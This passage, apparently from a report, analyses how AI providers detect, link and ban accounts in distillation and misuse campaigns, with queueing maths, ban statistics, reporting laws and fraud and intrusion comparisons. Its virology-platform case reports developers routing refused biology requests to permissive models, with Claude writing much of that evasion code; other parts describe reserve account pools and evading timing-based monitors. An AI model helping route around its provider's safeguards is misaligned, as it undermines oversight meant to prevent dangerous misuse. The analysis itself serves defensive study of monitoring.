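Distillation campaigns, which collect a stronger model's answers to train another model, are the largest real test of linking accounts. Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do this secretly with Claude, and the company doesn't sell access in China. A distillation campaign therefore needs false accounts, and it needs many because it may collect millions of answers.

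In February 2026 Anthropic reported three such campaigns, by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with over 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 accounts. DeepSeek's campaign had over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot's over 3.4 million and MiniMax's over 13 million. Moonshot's used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise as one operation.

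Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that would look harmless in any one account. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, and this repetition was the evidence. It is much easier to notice than the false applicant's two CVs, but a campaign that needs only 50 requests doesn't have to produce such a pattern.

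Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By one standard this was early, because Anthropic had a chance to act before the model was finished. But Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, when it was detected, or how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place by then. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says the case let it follow a campaign from data collection to launch, which suggests that it didn't or couldn't shut MiniMax out immediately.

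Many of these accounts belonged to proxy networks. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The next table shows how little each account had to do. The last column is the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts, so it is only a rough average.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
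|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 10 days in 2026 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction | 10 days, June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |

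The Alibaba figures come from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

These numbers put limits on the delay. If Alibaba's campaign began on 22 April, Anthropic detected it within 49 days, because it had written to the senators by then. At no more than 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba needed at least 51 days to reach 151 million. Even if it had run at its peak rate from 1 May onwards, it would not have reached that total until 20 June. The campaign therefore continued for at least ten days after the letter, and time to containment was at least 59 days.

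Part of the reason is that Alibaba had a second pool of accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic doesn't give the date of that ban or the size of the second pool, or explain how the two pools relate to the almost 25,000 accounts in its letter.

At the peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day. A monitor that needed 450 requests to decide would have caught a typical account in about 13 hours. But the campaign could continue without any one account, so a provider could detect each account within a day and still take two months to stop the campaign.

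*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes a provider as saying that its classifiers ban distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they start, with fewer than 0.1% false positives. That would be fast, but the figure is for individual accounts, not whole campaigns. Alibaba's accounts averaged more than 1,000 exchanges each in the spring. If they worked at the later peak rate, that took more than a day, so most of them can't have been banned within two hours.

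Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. China's commerce ministry rejects the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models, and also argues that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the political scientist Austin Horng-En Wang suggests that Anthropic may have published in February to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Anthropic openly supports such limits. This possible motive is a reason for caution about how it describes the campaigns, but it isn't evidence that the counts are wrong.

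### Finding the whole pool before banning it

When Anthropic identifies accounts from a proxy network, it tries to work out which organisation is behind them instead of banning them one at a time, so that it can act against everything it has linked to that organisation at once. If it closed 50 accounts out of 5,000, the operators would lose 1% of their capacity, learn that something about those 50 had led to their detection, and be able to change the other 4,950.

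Two accounts in the same proxy network don't necessarily belong to the same campaign. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and some of the network's other customers may only want help with ordinary tasks such as homework.

Waiting to close accounts lets the campaign continue while investigators work. The delay may be worthwhile for distillation, because each answer is worth little alone. One extra day at Alibaba's peak rate would add about 2% to its three-month total. If a group is breaking into a hospital, the delay would do too much harm, and the provider should close the accounts it knows about before looking for the rest.

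Investigators can detect a campaign's accounts sooner if they can quickly get from a few known ones to the rest. Khilar tested whether timing alone is enough to link them. A program usually decides which of a campaign's accounts sends the next request. If eight copies of the program's worker share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending the next request, at most eight accounts are ever busy at once. The accounts take turns in a way that 40 independent users wouldn't, whatever the requests are about.

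Khilar added simulated campaigns to three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public AI platform with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts each hour. The method started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked the others on the platform by how closely their timing fitted. For several common ways of splitting requests among accounts, the method needed 20 minutes of data to rank a campaign account above an unrelated one at least 94% of the time.

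The method is fast enough to finish between a first alert and a ban, but its list of accounts still needs checking. In Khilar's tests with three kinds of campaign software, only 29–72% of the top-ranked accounts belonged to the campaign when the list had as many accounts as the campaign. An honest company that divides its work among ten accounts produces the same timing as a campaign, so the first few accounts must be identified from evidence of actual misuse. Operators who know about the method can evade it, though doing so sometimes slows their campaigns considerably.

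Searching by timing works much less well without any known accounts. If honest groups that split their requests across accounts outnumber campaigns by ten to one, only about one alarm in eleven points to a campaign. Each of the three hours of Chutes traffic already contained a group of 12 to 56 real accounts that took turns like this. Khilar couldn't tell whether any of them was doing anything wrong.

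Providers can also use content to extend a list of suspect accounts. In the WildChat study, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and found 96–100% of them by looking for similar interests. That result is optimistic, because the method used the campaign's actual size and thresholds chosen with hindsight. Still, both studies suggest that a provider should first look for a few accounts it can be sure about, then use them to find others.

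### Checking identities

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring across accounts has limits when the provider can't link the identities behind them. A provider can try to prevent this by making new identities harder to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters used those routes most.

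Identity checks work best against campaigns that need many accounts. Suppose a false identity good enough to pass costs $20. A campaign with 25,000 accounts would have to spend $500,000, and the same again after a complete ban. The false applicant needs only two accounts and would pay $40, less than a tenth of one day's wages.

The checks don't stop the use of stolen API keys, since the key's owner is a genuine customer who may have passed every check. They also can't stop a real person from verifying an account and then renting it out. A shell company can probably pass them too. MiniMax set up a proxy service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

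An identity check requires ordinary users to give a passport or similar document to a company that may also hold their questions about an illness or a divorce. Some people don't have suitable documents, and others have good reasons not to attach their name to their questions, such as when they are writing about a violent partner. Sun and colleagues also note that strong identity requirements reduce access and privacy.

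Requiring identity documents only from suspicious accounts spares most users, but it can still affect many innocent people. If the signals wrongly flagged one user in 200, a service with ten million users would demand documents from 50,000 innocent people. For most of them, that would still be better than a ban, because they could prove their identity and keep using the service.

Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or about one for every 30 appeals. The low rate might mean that most of the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely changed their minds. The figures also leave out innocent users who didn't appeal.

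### Sharing indicators between providers

Campaigns can spread across companies as well as accounts. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, wanted to copy the hacking skills of a leading American model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of the safeguards, then collected answers from another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Each provider could see only part of this, and Anthropic might easily have mistaken the grading requests for ordinary quality control.

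If one provider shares an indicator, such as a payment detail or a proxy server's address, another can start its search from that instead of waiting to gather enough evidence of its own. In February, Anthropic used observations from industry partners to confirm who was behind some of the campaigns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

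Antitrust law may be holding back information sharing between AI companies. Competitors that agree on whom to refuse can face legal trouble, because antitrust rules exist partly to stop companies from jointly shutting out customers and rivals. RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to clarify those rules so that AI companies could share information about detecting distillation. The request is reasonable for technical indicators. It would be more worrying if it led to a shared blacklist of customers, because companies that sell competing models would be deciding together who could use any of them.

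Sharing data between providers also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a freelancer and two others copy the decision, the freelancer loses three services and has to appeal to each of them, possibly without learning where the error began. Network addresses are especially risky to share because a residential proxy uses the address of a household whose members may not know that anyone else is using their connection. A provider that receives such an address has reason to look more closely at the accounts behind it, but would need evidence from the accounts themselves before banning anyone.

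## From alert to ban, and how soon banned users return

An account stays open after an alert while the provider decides whether the alert deserves attention (triage), investigates what the account has been doing, and chooses a response. Afterwards the provider may have to hear an appeal and warn victims or the authorities. The false applicant's first account stayed open for only four days after the alert, but a provider with a long queue could have taken weeks to close it.

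### Who handles an alert

Software does most of the initial detection. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users and outsiders can also report violations. OpenAI says its staff "may review" flagged content, wording that allows the company to act on some flags without human review.

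Human judgment matters most in investigating and in deciding ambiguous cases. OpenAI can warn a user or limit or end their access, and it considers how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. It may also explain its decision to the user. An innocent user needs that explanation to appeal, but it can help a guilty one avoid detection next time.

Even when the evidence against an account is clear, an investigator may leave it open for a while to find the rest of the network, as in the distillation cases. Leaving it open is less risky if a classifier is already blocking the account's dangerous requests. Limiting the account may be a compromise, but a sudden limit may warn the operators almost as clearly as a ban.

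### Ten thousand false alarms

In the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 campaigns, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless accounts raises about 10,000 false alarms. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours, a forty-hour week's work for 125 people.

Even if the monitor also flags 80 of the 100 campaigns, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who reads 16 cases a day would see a real campaign about once every eight working days, and might well get into the habit of dismissing flags.

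A second automated check can remove much of this work. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real campaigns, reviewers get about 500 harmless accounts and 72 campaigns, which take 286 hours to review. About one case in eight is then real. However, the second check misses eight more campaigns, and these figures assume that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. In practice it often will, because both checks can mistake a security tester's work for an attack.

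The provider can also wait for more evidence before raising an alert. For the classifier that flags 5% of a campaign's requests, making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alert by only about 56 requests, which the false applicant makes in less than two days. A similar reduction here would spare reviewers about 9,000 cases. A stricter threshold could therefore lead to earlier bans for slow campaigns, because the alert would come slightly later but wait much less time for review.

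### How the queue grows

Reviewing 100 cases a day, at half an hour each, takes about seven people. Even if only 80 cases arrive on an average day, a queue forms at times because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

The simplest queueing model treats the whole team as a single desk with random arrivals and random review times. The mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

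W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the team can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. With 80 arrivals, W is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 95 arrivals it is 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but each case takes four times as long, because the team's spare capacity has dropped from 20 cases a day to five. At 99 arrivals, the mean is a full day.

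When the seven reviewers are modelled separately, the total time becomes only about 2.6 times as long as arrivals rise from 80 to 95, because the half-hour review itself doesn't get longer. The wait before anybody opens the case becomes about seven times as long.

Long investigations can have the same effect as extra alerts. If one of the seven reviewers leaves triage to investigate a large network, capacity falls to about 86 cases a day. With 80 arrivals a day, the mean time in the single-desk model is then three and a half times as long as before.

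These waits are still short compared with the weeks or months that many campaigns lasted. An extra hour hardly matters for the false applicant, but it matters a lot for attackers who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours. Delays become serious when more cases arrive than the provider can handle. At 110 cases a day, the backlog grows by ten cases daily until the provider hires more people or raises fewer alerts.

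A new monitor can also create a backlog all at once. If it flags 10,000 accounts as soon as the provider switches it on, a team that reviews 100 a day needs 100 working days to get through them. If the team takes the cases in random order, the average campaign would wait about ten weeks for review.

### Which cases to read first

Reviewers can shorten the wait for the worst cases by reading those first, if they can identify them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied this problem in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored its risk from 0 to 100.

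The score adds how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would reduce the score to zero if any one part was zero. A user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which makes the score useful for triage, where the aim is to act before there is a victim.

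Security analysts have traditionally judged attackers partly by their technical skill and the number of techniques they use. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found only a weak link between either measure and risk. Skill correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether they used a chat window, the API or Claude Code made no difference either. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

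The best single sign was lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others in a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The gap is modest, and the sign comes late, when the intruder is already inside. Anthropic expects it to become less useful as more attackers use AI for this stage.

The study is better evidence that these signs are weak than that they used to be stronger, because it has no comparable figures from before attackers had AI. It also covers only accounts that Anthropic had already banned and could describe in detail, so skill or a wide range of techniques might still help with the first task of triage, separating attackers from ordinary customers.

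Triage is also getting harder because the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it adds to reviewers' work either way. A team with time to investigate 40 of every 100 accounts could have covered all the medium- and higher-risk ones in the first half, but only about 70% of them in the second.

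The researchers think the most dangerous attackers now stand out by the software they build around a model, which lets the model carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this. A reviewer may need to see a whole run to recognise it, so these cases could take longer than half an hour.

### What ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months. The last column shows overturned bans divided by appeals. This rate is approximate because some appeal decisions concern bans from an earlier period.

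| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

People can't have spent long reviewing most of these bans. At half an hour each, reviewing the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic reports for early 2026 would have taken about 5,500 people working full-time for the whole six months. Many were probably automatic bans of mass-produced accounts. Anthropic says it often removes accounts in Chinese proxy networks, like those behind the dating-app scheme, through general measures against account abuse. A ban can also result from a breach of commercial terms or use from an unsupported country, without any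 misuse campaign.

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's transparency page doesn't explain why overturned bans rose faster. Faster banning may have caught more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

The number of overturned bans can greatly understate the number of wrongful ones. If every innocent user had appealed and won in late 2025, the 1,700 overturned bans would be all the mistakes. If only a quarter appealed and reviewers recognised half of those as innocent, there would have been 13,600 wrongful bans, eight times as many but still under 1% of all bans. Some users who did break the rules may also have won their appeals, and counting their bans as mistakes would overstate the number of wrongful bans.

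A provider could get a much better estimate by having experienced investigators review 1,000 randomly chosen bans from scratch, whether or not anyone appealed. At half an hour per ban, the review would take about 500 hours.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports government requests for data and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes data on enforcement and complaints under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. But its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these data count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content.

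The EU data include median times to act on reports from users and outside organisations. These times start when the report is made, so they can't measure time to detection. The medians for broad categories also aren't weighted by the number of reports in each subcategory. If OpenAI took one hour to act on each of 1,000 reports in one subcategory and 99 hours on each of ten reports in another, the published median for the broad category would be 50 hours.

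### Telling victims and the authorities

Closing an account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so a warning can matter as much as the ban. After banning the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic contacted victims, industry partners and government authorities. In the dating-app case, it gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores. Providers have a lot of discretion over such warnings, because the new laws on AI incidents cover only severe cases.

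| Place | Usual deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| EU | Without undue delay | No separate rule in the AI Act's duty for these models | The developer learns of the incident |

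The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". A misuse campaign would normally count only if it caused harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

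The false applicant is far below this threshold. GTG-1002 probably is too, since people approved its main stages and Anthropic reported no damage on that scale. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so its law would also exclude most campaigns.

The EU's AI Act covers more, because it counts a single death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property as a serious incident. Its reporting duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A ransomware campaign that shut down a hospital could plausibly qualify, but most fraud and propaganda would not.

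None of these deadlines runs from the first misuse. If a qualifying campaign began on 1 March and the developer discovered it on 1 September, a report on 16 September would be on time in California but late in New York, which would require it by 4 September. Under the New York rule, as quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI, a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. A developer there can't gain time by delaying its final conclusion, but it could still have missed the campaign for six months without breaking the deadline.

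Outsiders won't learn much about delays from the reports either. California's form must cover the date of the incident, but the law doesn't require it to cover when the misuse began or when the developer first had an alert. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised and combined.

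### The virology platform

The virology platform case shows that an investigation can reveal much more than the initial alert, and that a ban may achieve little. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it a new or stronger property. Chikungunya disease has no licensed treatment and can cause weeks or months of severe pain. Such research could help develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

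The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians while placing their work at a military research institute.

Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure under zero data retention. Its developers also used Claude, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts outside that arrangement, to build the platform. Because Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, they wrote a fallback that passed refused requests to a competitor's model.

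Anthropic waited until the end of its investigation, still in May, to ban all the associated accounts. It worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

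After the ban, the developers changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. They wrote a test that failed if Claude received a question it would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

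If the scientists meant harm, which Anthropic doesn't claim, they would have been harder to stop once their questions were diverted to other models. The first alert came from a question that Claude refused, and the new version of the platform was built to keep such questions away from Claude. Without those questions, Anthropic would have to rely more on other evidence, such as how the accounts were created or what code the developers asked for.

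### The share of time with access

For people who keep coming back, the delay before each ban matters only in relation to how long the ban keeps them out. Suppose a group has access for D days, loses it, and returns after R days, and that this keeps happening. After n rounds, n(D + R) days have passed and the group has had access for nD of them. Its share of time with access is therefore

D/(D + R)

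If the times vary from round to round, their averages determine the long-run share of time the group has access. With a time to containment of 14 days and a return time of three days, the group has access 82% of the time. Cutting the time to containment to one day reduces this to 25%.

| Time to containment | Back after 1 day | Back after 3 days | Back after 14 days | Back after 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
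| 14 days | 93% | 82% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 days | 88% | 70% | 33% | 14% |
| 1 day | 50% | 25% | 7% | 2% |

A provider that needs 14 days to contain a campaign could also limit the group to being active 25% of the time by keeping it out for 42 days after each ban. Keeping out a group that needs thousands of accounts for that long is more realistic than keeping out a single user, who can buy another subscription in minutes.

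Under the formula, a group that has access for 14 days and is then out for three has access 82% of the time. Containing the group one day sooner lowers that share to 81%, while keeping it out one day longer lowers it to 78%. Providers that are slow to contain campaigns would therefore gain more at first from making it harder to return. Once containment takes less time than return, containing a group one day sooner lowers the share more than keeping it out one day longer.

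Faster containment also makes access more expensive. If each new identity costs $20, a group that keeps its access for 14 days pays about $1.43 per day of use, while one that loses it after a day pays $20. That might discourage a spammer, but not the false applicant.

The real values of D and R probably change with each round. A provider that has already investigated a group knows its payment details and habits, and may recognise it sooner next time. After banning the Moscow procurement manager, Anthropic added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts. But the group also learns, as the virology platform did.

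The formula also assumes that a ban leaves the group with no access. If a group, like Alibaba, has spare accounts ready, R is close to zero and the group has access nearly all the time, even if the provider bans each account within an hour.

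## Detection delays in financial fraud and network intrusions

AI providers publish little about how quickly they notice misuse, but investigators of fraud and computer break-ins have measured similar delays for years. Their figures show that losses grow the longer a crime goes unnoticed, and that average delays can easily mislead.

### Card payments and workplace fraud

When a customer taps a card, the bank's software scores the payment for signs of fraud, usually in a fraction of a second, so the bank can decline it before any money moves. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), a survey of prediction problems in which the patterns keep changing, contrasts card payments, which a bank has to decide on fast enough to stop the crime, with loans, which it can take a few days to decide on.

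Each new payment gives the bank another chance to detect the fraud. If a thief makes five payments of $200 before the bank blocks the card, the bank knows that the thief took exactly $1,000.

Employers have no such checkpoint for fraud by their own staff. A manager might approve monthly invoices from a company that they secretly own, and the invoices would look ordinary. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds like this. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median duration was 12 months and the median loss was $104,000. Thefts of cash on hand lasted a median of nine months, compared with 18 months for false expense claims and 24 months for falsified accounts.

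Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and automated transaction monitoring only 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers, whose tips therefore exposed roughly one fraud in seven.

When automated monitoring did expose a fraud, the fraud had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for tips and 24 for notifications from the police. The ACFE concludes that employers who actively look for fraud can find it up to four times faster. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of active methods, because the police may hear mostly about frauds that the employer's own checks have already missed for a year or more.

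The median time employers took to detect fraud fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 months in the 2022 edition, and has stayed there since.

### Whether early detection reduces losses

The ACFE also groups the frauds by how long they lasted. The last column below shows each median loss divided by the midpoint of its duration range, so the figures are rough.

| Duration | Share of frauds | Median loss | Loss per month |
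|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | Under $19,000 |

Losses rise with duration, but that doesn't prove that catching the longer frauds sooner would have prevented the extra losses. The frauds that ended within six months might have been small schemes that would have cost little even if they had lasted longer.

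The last column is some evidence against that explanation. Small schemes should cost less per month, but the shortest frauds cost at least as much per month as those that lasted three or four years. This is consistent with most fraudsters stealing at a fairly steady rate until somebody stops them. However, the survey asked each member to describe only the largest case they had investigated. A three-month fraud had to be unusually expensive to be a member's largest case, so $13,000 a month is probably too high for short frauds in general.

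Differences between the fraudsters also explain part of the pattern. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted eight months and cost $50,000. Senior people can take more each month and hide it more easily, so they probably commit a larger share of the longest frauds. Catching an accounts clerk after two months instead of eight would save an employer far less than the difference in losses between a clerk's fraud and a director's.

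Losses can also differ greatly between groups of frauds with the same median duration. Frauds committed by one person, two people, and three or more people all lasted a median of 12 months, but the median loss was $55,000 for one person and $324,000 for three or more.

Comparing employers that have a particular safeguard with those that don't has the same problem. Where employers used software to look for suspicious transactions, the median fraud lasted nine months and cost $70,000, compared with 16 months and $150,000 elsewhere. Where they had a code of conduct, the figures were 12 months and $100,000, compared with 18 months and $200,000. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Employers that have one probably also have auditors, training and a hotline, and the survey can't separate the effect of any one safeguard, including monitoring software, from the rest.

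Stopping an ongoing fraud must prevent whatever the fraudster would have taken next, but the survey can't show how much that is. The ACFE says that each extra month undetected cost $9,400. This is an average rate across very different schemes, and nobody has measured what would have happened if the same fraud had ended a month earlier. For falsified accounts, the rate of $41,700 a month doesn't describe money that left the company, because the ACFE counted the size of the false entries as the loss.

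### Labels that arrive late

A bank that approves a fraudulent payment usually finds out when the cardholder complains. Until then, its records label the payment as genuine. This matters because the bank trains its fraud software on past payments and their labels.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) gives two reasons why those labels are unreliable. Investigators have time to check only a limited number of alerts, and some customers rarely look at their statements. A bank may therefore get a correct label weeks late or never.

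Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraudulent payments in March. The bank's software flags 400 of them, and investigators confirm those straight away. Cardholders report another 100 by the end of March and 350 more by the end of June, and nobody ever notices the remaining 150.

| When the bank checks | Frauds it knows about | Share its software appears to have caught |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 500 | 80% |
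| End of June | 850 | 47% |
| If it knew everything | 1,000 | 40% |

A bank that judged its software at the end of March would think the software was twice as good as it was. If the bank retrained it that day, the training data would include 500 fraudulent payments marked as genuine, and the software would learn to approve the kinds of fraud it already tended to miss.

Waiting until June gives the bank better labels, but criminals may have changed their methods by then. Researchers call this concept drift. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the relation between a payment's features and its chance of being fraudulent stays the same, from real drift, in which that relation changes. In real drift, for example, 1 in 1,000 late-night gift card purchases might be fraudulent in March and 1 in 20 in June, after a gang discovers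 that a shop's checks are weak. Software trained on the March payments would badly underestimate the June risk. According to the paper, a model with no way to handle such changes performs much worse than expected.

A common way to handle delayed fraud labels is to combine old and new evidence. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that takes a weighted average of the scores from two classifiers. The "delayed classifier" learns from older payments whose labels have had time to arrive, and the "feedback classifier" learns from alerts that investigators checked recently. The bank can therefore react to a new scam within days of the first confirmed case, even though most complaints about it will arrive weeks later.

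Investigators check payments that the software flags, so recent alerts provide little information about frauds that it misses. Customer complaints arrive later, but they reveal those frauds too. A bank could get some of the same information by having investigators check a few ordinary-looking payments each day, but they would spend most of that time on honest customers.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

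Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, helps organisations investigate break-ins and has published statistics on them since 2010. Its main measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder goes undetected. Investigators usually have to work out the start date by tracing the intrusion back to the earliest evidence they can find.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. About 42% of intrusions were detected within a week, but 38% took more than a month to detect and 12% took more than six months.

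The time also depended on who noticed the intrusion:

| Who discovered the intrusion | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Median dwell time in 2024 | Median dwell time in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security firm | 43% | 34% | 11 days | 25 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |

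Organisations discovered more of the intrusions themselves in 2025, and slightly faster, even though the overall median dwell time rose. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and fraudulent North Korean IT workers. Both had a median dwell time of 122 days, and several of the IT workers went unnoticed for over a year.

These intruders are hard to detect for much the same reason as the false applicant. An IT worker has a real company login and a reason to use it. Spies often steal a genuine login and use administrative tools already on the network, so much of what they do resembles ordinary maintenance.

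When criminals break into networks for quick money, one group often gains access and hands it to another, such as a ransomware gang, which does the damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the shorter edition on Google's website, puts the median time from break-in to hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often works directly with the second group and installs that group's tools during the initial infection.

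In 2022, a security team that removed every minor infection within eight hours would have acted before more than half of these hand-offs. No human team can remove an infection in 22 seconds, but that figure measures only how soon the second group has access, and the damage usually comes later. Ransomware intrusions had a median dwell time of nine days, so defenders often still had time to act on an early alert. Even so, a security team can no longer leave a minor alert until the next day on the assumption that only a minor criminal is involved.

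### Why a falling median can mislead

Mandiant's median time from intrusion to detection fell from 416 days in 2011, when victims discovered only 6% of intrusions themselves, to 10 days in 2023. Defenders have improved since 2011, but some of the decline has a less encouraging explanation.

Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment, which ends the dwell time even if the victim's security failed to detect them. A short dwell time is therefore not always evidence of good detection. In 2025, attackers announced the intrusion themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. The median dwell time in those cases was five days, compared with 12 days when victims discovered the intruders on their own.

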